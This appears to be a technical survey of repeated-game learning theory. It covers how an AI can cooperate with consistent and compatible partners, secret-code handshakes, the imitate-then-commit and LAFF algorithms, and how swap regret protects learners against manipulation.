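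The loss can be large. In games where agents minimize costs, the worst such pattern can have up to twice the total cost of the worst Nash equilibrium if there are two agents with two moves each. If either agent has a third move, this ratio has no upper limit. Monnot and Piliouras found that the two costs were equal in many randomly generated games, and that large ratios were rare. But a ratio of 1 only means that learning does no worse than the worst equilibrium, which in the coordination game could be (B, B).

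An AI that knows the payoffs need not accept this. If it always plays A, a partner that plays B loses 1 each time compared with always playing A. A partner whose average regret is at most 0.06 can therefore play B in at most 6% of rounds, so the AI earns at least 0.94 a round. Consistency alone is enough here, because it forces the partner to follow. (An AI could use the same pressure for its own benefit at the partner's expense.)

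This method fails when the AI doesn't know what its partner wants. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues therefore let each agent have private payoffs and measure success by altruistic regret, which they define as how much less the partner earns than it would in the undominated equilibrium that is worst for the partner.

In their example game, each agent's payoff depends only on the other's move. Suppose the retailer's AI can pack goods on pallets or in crates, and the choice doesn't affect the retailer's own payoff. One method earns the haulier 4 and the other earns it 2, and which method earns more depends on the haulier's lorries. The haulier's AI chooses between two loading doors, one of which earns the retailer 3 and the other 1, and the choice makes no difference to the haulier.

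Nothing the haulier's AI does affects its own payoff, so it has no external regret however it behaves. It may use the same door every day and never show whether it prefers pallets. The retailer's AI can then only guess, and with probability 1/2 the haulier loses 2 per round. Even unlimited records of how such agents dealt with one another would not help if their moves never depended on their preferences.

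Compatible agents could not behave like this. The only undominated equilibrium payoffs are 3 for the retailer and 4 for the haulier, so two compatible agents must find out each other's preferences.

### Compatible partners can punish one mistake forever

If partners are compatible with one another but not necessarily consistent, nothing restricts how they treat anyone who departs from their convention. They may be grim triggers. Loftin and colleagues note in the 2024 preprint that excluding grim triggers would not rule out the partners from the impossibility theorem. In a game of fixed length, even a partner that would eventually forgive may not do so before the game ends.

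Bandyopadhyay and colleagues construct a partner that punishes strangers even though it earns less by doing so. Suppose there are 11 moves, of which ten earn an agent 1 and the last earns it 0, whatever the other agent does. In the first four rounds, each member of the class plays a nearly random sequence of good moves. In the fifth, each must answer the other's sequence with the move set by a rule that all members know. If an agent answers with the wrong move, its partner plays the worthless move for the rest of the game.

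Two members always pass and earn 1 every round. An outsider that guesses among the ten good moves fails with probability 9/10, and if it fails in a game of 100 rounds, its partner loses 95 points. A consistent partner would never react to a failed guess this way, because each worthless move adds 1 to its external regret. If partners need not be consistent, the AI has to imitate a member of the class almost perfectly.

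### Secret codes

An outsider who makes both assumptions still doesn't know how to cooperate. In 2023, Loftin and colleagues pointed out that any socially intelligent class can be turned into another one by adding a secret code. Members of the new class open with an arbitrary sequence of moves. If the other agent doesn't play its part of the sequence, they immediately switch to some consistent strategy.

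The new class still meets the definition as long as the code is short compared with the game. A 20-round code can add at most 20 to an agent's total regret, or 0.002 per round over 10,000 rounds. But with two possible moves in each round, an outsider has almost no chance of guessing the code, because there are 1,048,576 possible sequences.

Loftin and colleagues conclude that cooperating with every socially intelligent agent is as hard as cooperating with every consistent agent. They cite the 2022 impossibility theorem as proof that this can't be done in general. But the theorem puts no condition on the partner's own payoffs. If the partner doesn't care which label it names, every strategy is consistent and the theorem applies directly. If the late-rewarding partner also earns 1 for a match, it is not consistent, because it keeps naming random labels to an AI that has settled on label 3.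 The AI can then bypass the code by committing to one label, just as it could commit to A.

The 2025 proof closes this gap by combining a code with private payoffs. In the delivery example, a haulier's AI could tell only partners that give the right code whether it prefers pallets. With everyone else, it could use the same door every day, which is consistent behaviour. An outsider would again have to guess, even though every member of the class is rational and cooperates with every other member.

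A code can be an ordinary custom rather than a deliberate secret. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe two surgeons who start working together and both operate cautiously at first. One shows her experience by gradually speeding up, while the other shows his inexperience by staying cautious. Surgeons may learn this custom through their training, but an AI that had never encountered it could miss the signal or send the wrong one.

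People can also stop revealing their preferences once cooperation has failed. In an example from *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, an AI assistant allocates work unfairly to colleagues who have told it about personal constraints. The colleagues then stop mentioning their constraints, and the assistant doesn't know to ask about them.

Long codes have a practical weakness because members can make mistakes too. If each agent gets 1% of its moves wrong, two members complete a 20-round code without error only about 67% of the time. Loftin and colleagues do not determine how much noise a socially intelligent class can withstand. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues instead give the AI records of how members interact with one another, so it can learn their conventions before it meets them.

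### When mutual defection counts as cooperation

Agents that always defect in the prisoner's dilemma are both consistent and compatible, so they form a socially intelligent class. By this standard, a retailer and a haulier whose AIs always understated their spare capacity to each other would count as cooperating successfully.

The model allows members to cooperate in short games but requires them to defect in most rounds of long ones, even though reciprocity is most worthwhile in long relationships. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, defecting earns exactly 1/3 more than cooperating in every round. In a game long enough that average external regret can be at most 0.06, an agent can therefore cooperate in at most 18% of rounds. For 100 rounds, Theorem 4.3 gives an allowance of 0.60, which even an agent that always cooperates would meet.

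Loftin and colleagues knew about this problem and accepted it because they needed a standard of cooperation that consistent agents can meet. If both agents follow an equilibrium of the stage game, neither expects any regret. If the standard were mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, no consistent agent could meet it in a long game, and the class would be empty. The standard is also demanding when both agents have the same payoffs, because the best possible outcome is then always an equilibrium. In the coordination game, for example, only (A, A) meets it.

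Powers and Shoham had also set a precedent in 2004 by using undominated equilibria as their standard for self-play, which Powers and colleagues later replaced with Pareto efficiency.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues add that the populations they have in mind, such as surgeons, have had a long time to develop conventions, and that people who can't work with their colleagues don't remain in the profession. This is a good reason to expect compatible behavior, but also to expect more than the definition requires, because colleagues who have worked together for years often do each other favors that would not be in their interest in a single encounter.

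Defining consistency by policy regret would allow an agent to cooperate with tit-for-tat, but no agent can keep its policy regret low against every partner. The designer would therefore have to limit the definition to a set of partners, and so specify a second partner class to define the first.

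## How much must an AI observe of a population before it can cooperate with its members?

An AI that knows only that its partners are consistent and compatible can fail to cooperate with them if they use secret codes. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues therefore let the AI study recordings of the population before it joins. For example, the retailer's developers might obtain logs of K past relationships between other retailers and hauliers, each covering all T rounds. Their AI must then work with a haulier it has never met.

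The logs also list each agent's type, meaning its private payoffs, but the AI won't know the new haulier's type. (Real logs would rarely say what each company wanted, but the algorithm described below doesn't use this information.)

Members of the population may follow different strategies, but the AI doesn't have to work out which one its partner is using. Meeting a random member is equivalent to meeting a single agent that picks its strategy at random before the first round.

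### Why the partner's payoff is the yardstick

Altruistic regret, the paper's measure of success, counts only what the partner earns. As a formula, it is

$$R^{\text{alt}}\ =\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,v_2(s^*)-u_2(x_t,y_t)\,\big]$$

Here u₂(xₜ, yₜ) is the partner's payoff in round t, and v₂(s\*) is its payoff in the benchmark equilibrium s\*. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues have in mind an AI whose job is to help, such as one that assists surgeons. They expect outcomes with low regret for the partner will usually suit the AI too.

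In their example, an experienced surgeon (first payoff) operates with an inexperienced one (second payoff):

| | Partner is fast | Partner is balanced | Partner is cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is fast | 4, 2 | 5, 4 | 3, 3 |
| AI is balanced | 5, 4 | 6, 6 | 4, 5 |
| AI is cautious | 3, 3 | 4, 5 | 7, 7 |

If the AI takes the experienced role, the benchmark for its partner's payoff is 7, because the only undominated equilibrium is for both to be cautious. If the AI works fast with a cautious partner, the partner gets 3, so the altruistic regret is 4 per operation. If both are balanced, the regret is 1.

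An AI can have no altruistic regret without being generous to its partner. In Chicken, the partner's worst undominated equilibrium gives it 1, so an AI that always dares has no altruistic regret as long as its partner yields. The measure also doesn't count the retailer's profits in the earlier game with pallets and loading doors. The retailer's AI could pack everything as the haulier likes and have no altruistic regret, even if the haulier used the worse door every day.

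### Counting handshakes

Suppose the members of a population recognize one another by a handshake that lasts k rounds. Each agent makes k moves and has N options each time, so there are N²ᵏ possible handshakes. Assume that all of them are equally likely, that the recordings contain M different ones, and that the AI can complete any handshake it has seen. If it meets a new one, it has to guess its k moves, and it guesses them all correctly with probability N⁻ᵏ. Its chance of failing is therefore

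$$\left(1-\frac{M}{N^{2k}}\right)\left(1-N^{-k}\right)$$

To keep this at or below d, the recordings must contain at least

$$M\ \ge\ N^{2k}\left(1-\frac{d}{1-N^{-k}}\right)$$

different handshakes. With two moves and five rounds there are 1,024 handshakes, and an AI that may fail 10% of the time must have seen 919 of them. Since random recordings often repeat a handshake, it would need about 2,330 recordings on average to see that many. For a ten-round handshake, it must have seen about 944,000 different ones.

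The paper's 2024 preprint derives the same chance of failure but mistakenly divides by N − 1 instead of Nᵏ − 1 when solving for M. In the five-round example, the printed formula would require 28,468 different handshakes, but only 1,024 exist.

The count also relies on the strong assumption that the AI's correct moves depend on what its partner does. If each member announced its type with a fixed sequence, the AI could copy the sequence of any one recorded member and pass every time. The published version replaces this argument with a handshake that the AI cannot pass by copying.

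### A handshake that asks a question

This is the handshake from the earlier example with 11 moves, but with sequences of k − 1 moves instead of four. The members are compatible but not consistent. With K recordings, any strategy the AI could learn has an expected altruistic regret of at least

$$\frac{T-k}{e}\cdot\frac{N-2}{N-1}\cdot\min\left\{\frac12,\ \frac{(N-1)^{k-1}-1}{2K+1}\right\}$$

against some such population. T − k is the number of rounds lost after a wrong answer, and (N − 2)/(N − 1) is the chance that a guess among the good moves is wrong. The remaining factors limit how likely the AI is to meet a sequence that is missing from its data.

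One population that fits the formula uses a single sequence most of the time and each of the others with probability 1/(2K + 1). The K recordings contain 2K sequences, so any particular rare one is missing with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. The worst population therefore depends on how much data the AI has. With 11 moves and 100 rounds, the AI can't be sure of keeping its expected regret below 1 point unless it has at least this many recordings:

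| Length of handshake (k) | Recordings |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 157,000 |
| 7 | 15 million |

The number of recordings needed still grows exponentially when the members are also consistent. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove a similar bound for socially intelligent populations, in which a code can last about εT rounds, where T is the length of the game and ε is the limit on average regret. In a game of 100 rounds with a limit of 0.46, that is about 46 rounds. With two moves, the number of recordings needed would be proportional to 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion.

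A useful guarantee therefore requires the further assumption that members finish exchanging signals early. The paper assumes that they are compatible both over the whole game and over its first T̃ rounds, where T̃ is much smaller than T.

### Imitate, then commit

An AI can then copy the population for T̃ rounds and rely on its partner's consistency for the rest of the game. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call this imitate-then-commit:

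1. Build an imitation strategy from the recordings. After any recorded history, the AI makes each move as often as members did. After any other history, it moves at random.
2. Follow this strategy for T̃ rounds.
3. Pick one of those rounds at random and note the partner's move. Then take all the rounds in which the partner made that move, and work out how often the AI made each of its own moves in them.
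4. Choose moves with these frequencies in every remaining round.

Imitation lets the AI pass the handshake, and the AI doesn't need to know its own type because it copies the average member. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues add that people are more likely to tolerate an assistant that behaves as a colleague would, even if it is not yet efficient.

Chicken shows why the third step is needed. Suppose members take turns at daring, so the partner averages 2.5 during the imitation phase. If the AI then dared at random half the time, the partner could average at most 2, by daring every round. Imitate-then-commit instead picks one round. If the partner yielded in that round, the AI dares from then on, and the partner's best reply earns it 1. If the partner dared, the AI yields from then on and the partner earns 4. Each case has probability 1/2, so the partner expects 2.5, the same as during the imitation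 phase.

The same reasoning works in any game. If the partner repeated its move from the chosen round, it would expect to earn its average payoff from the imitation phase, and its best reply earns at least as much. Because the AI has stopped changing its behavior, a consistent partner must do almost as well as the best reply over a long game. Compatibility ensures that the average payoff during imitation was good.

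The guarantee holds only on average over the AI's random choice, so a haulier that is unlucky in Chicken earns 1 a round for the rest of the game. The AI also doesn't try to improve on what happened during imitation. The algorithm only counts moves, although Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe it as inferring the partner's type. If two agents spent 60% of the imitation phase on morning slots and 40% on evening slots, the AI would settle on evenings with probability 0.4, even if both firms preferred mornings.

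### Imitating for ten rounds or for the whole game

Results on imitation learning, in which a learner copies recorded behavior without seeing any rewards, help determine how much data is needed. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the worst-case loss grows with the number of situations the learner may have to handle and with the square of the length of the task. It grows with the square because one mistake can make the learner fail in every remaining round. A learner that makes its first mistake with probability 1% in each round, and never recovers, fails in an average of 37 rounds out of 100.

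In a repeated game, every history is a separate situation. The published bound on how far the AI's imitation phase can differ from a real member's is

$$D\ =\ \min\left\{1,\ \frac{N^{2(\tilde T+1)}\,\tilde T\,\ln K}{K}\right\}$$

if we leave out constant factors. With two moves, bringing D down to 0.1 takes roughly this many recordings:

| Rounds imitated | Recordings |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3 million |
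| 10 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | 10⁶⁶ |

With imitate-then-commit, the exponent depends only on the length of the imitation phase, so the table applies equally to a game of 100 rounds and one of 10,000. If an AI had to imitate members throughout a 10,000-round game, the number of recordings it needed would have more than 6,000 digits.

Ten billion business relationships is still far more than any developer could record. The bound has to cover populations with many rare histories, so an AI might need much less data for a more predictable population.

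### A total or an average?

The full guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R^{\text{alt}}}{T}\right]\ \le\ D+\varepsilon_1+\delta_1+\frac{T-\tilde T}{T}\,(\varepsilon_0+\delta_0)$$

where ε₁ and δ₁ are the margin and failure probability for compatibility over T̃ rounds, and ε₀ and δ₀ are those for consistency over T rounds.

Suppose a game has 10,000 rounds, two moves, payoffs between 0 and 1, and an imitation phase of ten rounds. Suppose also that members signal in the first round and then play an equilibrium without error, so ε₁ is 0.1 and δ₁ is 0. The previous section's figures for consistency give ε₀ = 0.045 and δ₀ = 0.05. With 10 billion recordings, D is about 0.1 and the whole bound is about 0.30.

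The preprint states a similar bound for the total regret, as does *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*. But the last step of the preprint's proof divides by T, so the bound is an average per round, and the published version corrects the statement. The haulier could therefore lose nearly 3,000 points in total over 10,000 rounds. If the bound applied to total regret, the haulier would lose less than a third of a point over those rounds, although consistency alone allows it to lose 450.

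A shorter imitation phase needs less data but gives a weaker guarantee. With five rounds, 3 million recordings are enough to bring D to 0.1, but the signalling round makes up a fifth of the phase, which raises ε₁ to 0.2 and the whole bound to about 0.40.

The proof also omits a small loss. Consistency limits the partner's regret over the whole game, so a partner that did well during imitation can do badly afterwards and still be consistent. Suppose both agents earn 1 for each match and alternate together between A and B for ten rounds. The partner earns 10, while always playing A would have earned it 5. If the AI then commits to A, the partner can play B for five more rounds before it has any external regret. Adding 2T̃/T to the bound is enough to cover such cases. This term is only 0.002 here, but it matters if imitation takes up a large part of the game.

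### From payoff tables to conversations

*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* applies these ideas to assistants built on language models. Its example is Alice, who leads a software team and spends weeks teaching an assistant to give her colleagues considerate feedback. The assistant still sends curt updates whenever the team is under pressure, and she eventually gives up on it.

The paper identifies two weaknesses of training on human conversations. A model may fail to imitate how people behave over very long histories. And if it behaves even slightly differently from a human colleague, people may start treating it in ways that don't appear in conversations between humans. The paper concludes that imitation may be the wrong objective for long collaborations, and that developers should look for objectives based on how people build lasting relationships.

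This conclusion is a conjecture, because the paper reports no experiments with language models and its theorem covers repeated payoff tables. The theorem's numbers can't carry over directly to language models. With only 1,000 possible messages per turn and five rounds of imitation, the factor N^(2(T̃+1)) would be 10³⁶, yet language models do learn to hold short conversations.

They can do so because they generalize from one history to another. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the data needed for imitation can depend on the logarithm of the number of candidate strategies, provided the candidates include the strategy being copied. In the 11-move handshake with k = 5, there are 10,000 possible sequences and ten possible answers to each, so there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible rules. The natural logarithm of that number is about 23,000. If developers could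 narrow the rules down to a million, the logarithm would be about 14.

The number of examples needed therefore grows exponentially because codes with no pattern are allowed. A custom such as the surgeons' gradual speeding up has an obvious pattern, so a model might learn it from far fewer examples. Foster and colleagues also tested text generation and found that the imitator's performance depended little on length, though the result was less clear than in their other tasks. This weakens the argument that long histories make imitation impractical.

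The worry about how people react to an imperfect imitator is harder to dismiss. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, 2024) considers an AI that learns from recordings how to coordinate a group. The AI can exactly match the results of the expert it imitates while everyone follows its instructions, and still leave someone with an arbitrarily large incentive to deviate. Recordings of cooperative members may not show what happens after a deviation. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) cites recent work finding that learning from recordings alone depends on how well they cover the situations that deviations lead to. An algorithm that can also interact avoids this dependence.

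People treat chatbots differently from other people. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) found that customers' messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar than messages to chatbots, but were equally informative. A model trained on 13,000 messages to human agents to recognize what customers wanted did 2.9% better, in relative terms, on messages to chatbots when its training data also included versions rewritten in other styles. The effect is small, and it concerns a customer's opening request.

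Developers have moved beyond imitating human conversation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning on conversations of up to 32 turns between an assistant and a simulated user, starting from filtered prompts written by real users. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) object that standard methods reward each reply on its own. They trained a model to choose replies that would lead to a better conversation with a simulated user over the next few turns. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, this raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

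Recordings are still valuable in this kind of training because they can show how users behave. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants with two kinds of simulated user and tested them with 283 people. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Training with it brought no improvement, as people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 51% of the time. The other simulator was trained on real users' messages to chatbots, and the assistant trained with it won 58% of comparisons with the original.

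These studies support training assistants on more than imitation, but they don't test whether users are consistent or compatible, or whether imitate-then-commit would work with them. Their conversations are also short compared with the several weeks over which Alice lost patience. Suh and colleagues stopped each training conversation after five user messages.

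## Can one AI handle several kinds of partner without inviting exploitation?

The retailer's developers may not know which class of partner their AI will meet. The haulier's AI might follow a fixed policy, learn from experience, or insist on unfair terms. The retailer's AI can try to work out which kind of partner it has and respond accordingly. But if the haulier's developers know how the retailer's AI will respond, they can choose an algorithm that exploits those responses.

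### Leading and following

An AI follows if it learns how its partner behaves and plays the best response. It leads if it sticks to a strategy and lets the partner find the best response.

In the earlier teaching example, which Powers and colleagues call the Stackelberg game, the AI always played up. This earned it 3 a round instead of 2, even though up is the worse move in any single round. The AI can do better still by mixing the two moves. If it plays up at random in 40% of rounds, the partner expects 0.8 a round from right, which earns the partner 2 when the AI plays up, and 0.6 from left, which earns the partner 1 when the AI plays down. The partner therefore still learns to play right, and the AI averages 3.6 a round, because it earns 3 when it plays up and 4 when it plays down.

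If the AI plays up slightly more than a third of the time, its average payoff is close to 3⅔. This is the AI's Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn from a partner that plays the best response to it. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a leader can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any partner with low external regret, under a mild condition on the game.

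Leading fails if the partner won't follow. Against a partner that always plays left, up earns 1 and down earns 2. The loss is larger in Chicken, where daring might mean insisting on one's own delivery terms and yielding might mean accepting the other firm's. An agent that dares while the other yields earns 4 and leaves the other with 1. If both agents lead by daring, they earn nothing because no delivery takes place. An AI that always follows avoids this outcome but gives every partner a reason to dare.

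### Why a safe AI can be bullied

Two algorithms are in a learning equilibrium if neither developer could earn more by switching to another algorithm. Powers and colleagues considered adding this condition to their criterion, but found that it conflicts with safety, the requirement to earn at least the security value against any opponent.

In Chicken the security value is 1. Against a partner that always dares, the AI gets 1 when it yields and 0 when it dares. To come within 0.05 of its security value, it must yield in at least 95% of rounds, which gives the partner an average of at least 3.8 a round. If both algorithms are safe, either developer could get at least 3.8 by switching to an algorithm that always dares, so both would have to get at least that much in any equilibrium. That is impossible, because the two payoffs in Chicken never add up to more than 5.

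Dropping the safety requirement does not solve the problem by itself. An AI that guarantees the best response to every fixed strategy must also yield to a partner that always dares. Any consistent AI must yield too, because each dare against such a partner adds 1 to its external regret.

To remove the incentive, the AI has to give up some payoff. Taking turns at daring earns each agent an average of 2.5 per round. If the AI yields to a permanent darer in a share y of rounds, the darer averages 4y and the AI averages y. The darer does no better than it would by taking turns only if y is at most 0.625, so the AI can average at most 0.625 against such a partner, compared with 1 if it always yielded.

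Powers and colleagues reply that an AI with a known algorithm is not necessarily worse off, because its partner may use that knowledge to coordinate with it, and if the partner doesn't, the security value limits the AI's losses. That limit offers little protection in Chicken, where the security value is less than half of what taking turns would earn.

### How LAFF chooses a strategy

DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, present an algorithm that accepts this kind of loss. LAFF, short for Lead and Follow Fairly, has a different benchmark for each of three partner classes:

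| Class | Members | Benchmark for the AI | In Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Unchanging strategies that depend on the last K rounds and always give every move some probability | Best response | Depends on the partner |
| Follower, demanding | Learners that respond to a settled AI only if they can earn a fair share | The AI's fair share | 2.5 |
| Follower, undemanding | Learners that respond to a settled AI whatever it offers | The best outcome the AI can enforce | 4 |
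| Adversarial | Any behavior at all | Security value | 1 |

The fair outcome maximizes the smaller of the two agents' gains over their security values. In Chicken, the agents can reach it by using a coin toss they both see to decide who dares.

LAFF can enforce an outcome only if punishment makes deviating unprofitable for the partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner gains 1 by defecting against a cooperating AI and loses at least 1 in each round of punishment. One round might only cancel the gain, so LAFF needs to remember and punish for two rounds. In Chicken, LAFF needs no extra punishment because a partner that departs from the coin toss already gets a lower payoff in that round.

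LAFF switches among four component strategies:

- The *Conditional Follower* uses Q-learning to look for the best response. If its average payoff stays clearly below a fairness threshold, it switches to the Egalitarian Leader.
- The *Bully Leader* insists on the enforceable outcome that is best for the AI.
- The *Egalitarian Leader* insists on the fair outcome.
- The *Conditional Maximin* strategy secures the AI's security value, but switches to the Egalitarian Leader if the partner is earning more than its fair share.

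LAFF starts with the most ambitious target. It moves to the next one only when its average payoff falls short by more than bad luck and learning time would explain, and it never returns to an earlier target.

| Step | Strategy | Target in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditional Follower | 4 |
| 2 | Bully Leader | 4 |
| 3 | Conditional Follower | 2.5 |
| 4 | Egalitarian Leader | 2.5 |
| 5 | Conditional Follower | 1 |
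| 6 | Conditional Maximin | None |

The Conditional Follower appears three times because the best response to a bounded-memory partner might earn more than the Bully Leader could, or it might earn an amount between two of the targets.

If the haulier's AI always dares and the fairness threshold is 2.5, yielding earns the Conditional Follower only 1, so it soon switches to the coin toss. LAFF then misses each target in turn until it reaches Conditional Maximin. That strategy yields at first, but when the partner's average rises above 2.5, it goes back to the coin toss and dares half the time for the rest of the game, whatever its partner does. The haulier's AI then averages 2, less than it would get by taking turns, and LAFF averages 0.5, half its security value.

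### What LAFF guarantees

With probability at least 1 − 5δ, LAFF's regret against the benchmark for each class grows no faster than

$$\left(S A\,\ln\frac{T^2}{\delta}\right)^{1/3} T^{2/3}$$

apart from a constant factor. A is the number of moves the AI has, and S is the number of situations it distinguishes. This is the same rate as for Q-learning in an environment that contains no other learner, so handling several classes does not slow the growth. But the bound is loose. With two moves each and a memory of two rounds, S is 1,024, because LAFF also keeps track of the shared coin tosses. Over a million rounds with δ = 0.01, the formula allows an average regret of about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, even before the constant factor.

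LAFF's non-exploitability guarantee covers bounded-memory partners that leave the AI clearly below the fairness threshold even when it responds as well as it can. If such a partner would earn more than its fair share against the AI's security strategy, LAFF ensures with high probability that the partner's long-run average payoff doesn't exceed that share. The guarantee doesn't cover an exploiter that changes its strategy during the game.

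To make this possible, DiGiovanni and Tewari exclude exploiters from their regret guarantee. It covers a bounded-memory partner only if that partner allows the AI to reach the fairness threshold, and an adversarial partner only if that partner doesn't earn much from the AI's security strategy. LAFF is therefore not safe in Powers and Shoham's sense, as the permanent darer in Chicken shows.

### LAFF and S++ in a tournament

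S++, an earlier algorithm, also switches between leading and following, but it will follow a partner that insists on an unfair bargain. DiGiovanni and Tewari compared it with LAFF and six other algorithms in 11 games with payoffs between 0 and 1. The table shows average payoffs in each of the two roles, since some games treat the players differently. The last column pairs each algorithm with whichever of the eight earns the most against it.

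| Algorithm | With a copy | With a bully | Bully's payoff | With the partner that earns most against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFF | 0.77, 0.74 | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.61, 0.61 | 0.77, 0.74 |
| S++ | 0.75, 0.76 | 0.65, 0.61 | 0.77, 0.86 | 0.73, 0.68 |
| Q-learning | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.68, 0.63 | 0.85, 0.91 | 0.68, 0.63 |

LAFF made bullying much less profitable, but it earned about 0.1 less than S++ against the bully. The best reply to LAFF among the eight algorithms was LAFF itself, so two copies of LAFF were in a learning equilibrium within this group. Manipulator, the older algorithm that begins by teaching its partner, was not in equilibrium with itself.

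LAFF's regret levelled off in most games, but in three it kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds against both a Q-learner and a short-memory partner that wasn't exploiting LAFF. DiGiovanni and Tewari suspect the problem lies in the tests that determine when LAFF switches, which depend on unknown quantities. They had tuned these tests on four other games, and even 200,000 rounds may have been too few for the theory to apply.

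### Manipulating a learner over time

A permanent darer makes one demand and sticks to it. A partner can also profit by changing its behavior to mislead an AI that learns. Deng and colleagues show this with a game much like the following one, in which I fix one small payoff at 0.1:

| | Partner plays top | Partner plays bottom |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays left | 0.1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| AI plays middle | −1, −2 | 1, −2 |
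| AI plays right | 0, −2 | 0, 2 |

The partner profits only when it plays bottom and the AI plays right. It can't profit on average by committing to one mixture of moves, because right is a best response only if the partner plays bottom at most half the time, and then the partner loses at least as much from top as it gains from bottom. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose the AI always chooses the move with the highest total payoff so far, and the partner plays top for 500 rounds, then bottom for 500. The AI plays left in the first half and reaches a total of 50. After the partner switches, left loses its lead within about 50 rounds. The AI then moves to right and stays there, because middle's total has not yet recovered from its losses in the first half. The partner earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or an average of 0.9 a round over the whole game.

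The AI finishes with a total of about 0 and no external regret, since playing any single move in all 1,000 rounds would not have earned more. But in the 450 rounds in which it played right, playing middle instead would have earned 450. Swap regret includes this loss because it measures how much more the AI could have earned by choosing a replacement for each move and playing it wherever the original move occurred.

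Deng and colleagues prove that a partner can't average more than its Stackelberg value against an AI with low swap regret. Many standard algorithms, including multiplicative weights, lack this protection because they favor moves with high total past payoffs. A partner can exploit this weakness only if the AI has at least three moves, because with two, low external regret implies low swap regret.

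Low swap regret doesn't stop a bully, though. In Chicken, an AI that always yields to a partner who always dares has no swap regret, yet the partner earns 4, the highest payoff in the game, without misleading anyone.

### How hard is manipulation in practice?

Finding the best way to manipulate a learner can be hard. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within some fixed amount of the best plan's, even if the partner knows the learner's algorithm exactly. This gives an AI limited protection, because the result concerns the hardest games. In the example above, the partner can exploit the learner with a plan that has a single switch.

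In zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, good plans are easy to compute, but the partner gains little from them because the learner's regret limits what the partner can gain beyond the value of the game. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, the partner can still gain an amount that grows with √T, where T is the number of rounds, even when the learner's information is noisy. Over a million rounds, this is roughly 0.001 a round, ignoring constant factors.

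Protection is harder when several AIs learn at once. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers whose algorithms all deal with the owner of one marketplace. Even if every seller has low swap regret, the owner may profit from manipulating them as a group. The paper gives algorithms that prevent this without shared randomness, but these algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. It also proves that no efficient algorithms can combine this protection with low external regret in all games, unless a widely held assumption about how hard equilibria are to compute is false.

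### An algorithm as a menu

An AI that commits to an algorithm in effect offers its partner a menu of the long-run patterns of joint play that the partner can bring about. A partner that knows the algorithm picks the pattern it likes best. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) uses this idea to compare algorithms when the AI doesn't know its partner's payoffs.

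They prove that a menu is feasible if, for every mixture of moves the partner might play, it includes that mixture together with some response by the AI. In Chicken, the AI can't remove the partner's option to always dare, but it can choose how to respond. If the partner always dares, an AI with low swap regret yields, which gives the partner a payoff of 4. LAFF instead dares half the time, which gives the partner a payoff of 2.

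One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if it earns the AI at least as much whatever the partner's payoffs are, and substantially more for at least one set of partner payoffs. In large classes of games, some other algorithm dominates multiplicative weights. No algorithm dominates one with low swap regret, and all algorithms with low swap regret offer the same menu. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) extends the protection against manipulation and the dominance result to a wider family of games, using a modified definition of swap regret.

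Infinitely many algorithms besides those with low swap regret are also undominated, including some with high regret. These results therefore don't single out low swap regret as the best choice, and refusing to play the best response is not necessarily a mistake. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also point to contracts in which both sides gain if the learner can be manipulated.

*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) shows how to efficiently compute the best algorithm with low external regret when the designer can attach probabilities to the partner's possible payoffs. The algorithm offers each type of partner a particular pattern of play and switches to an algorithm with low swap regret if the partner deviates. Without the regret requirement, the method can take exponentially longer when both the game and the number of types are large.

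### The partners an algorithm attracts

Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, treat the choice of algorithm as a game in its own right. The best reply to an AI with low swap regret is to lead it, so two such AIs are in equilibrium only if both already earn their Stackelberg values. For the games used so far, this test gives:

| Game | Stackelberg value for each agent | Are two AIs with low swap regret in equilibrium? |
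|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | Always, with both defecting |
| Coordination game | 2 | Only if they settle on A |
| Chicken | 4 | Never |

Brown and colleagues prove that in almost every game without an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, at least one developer would gain by replacing such a learner with a leader. Zero-sum games are an important exception. A leader that doesn't know the learner's payoffs must first find the best commitment. In some games this takes exponentially many rounds against a learner that relies on each move's total past payoff, but far fewer against one with low swap regret, so protecting an AI against manipulation can make it easier to lead.

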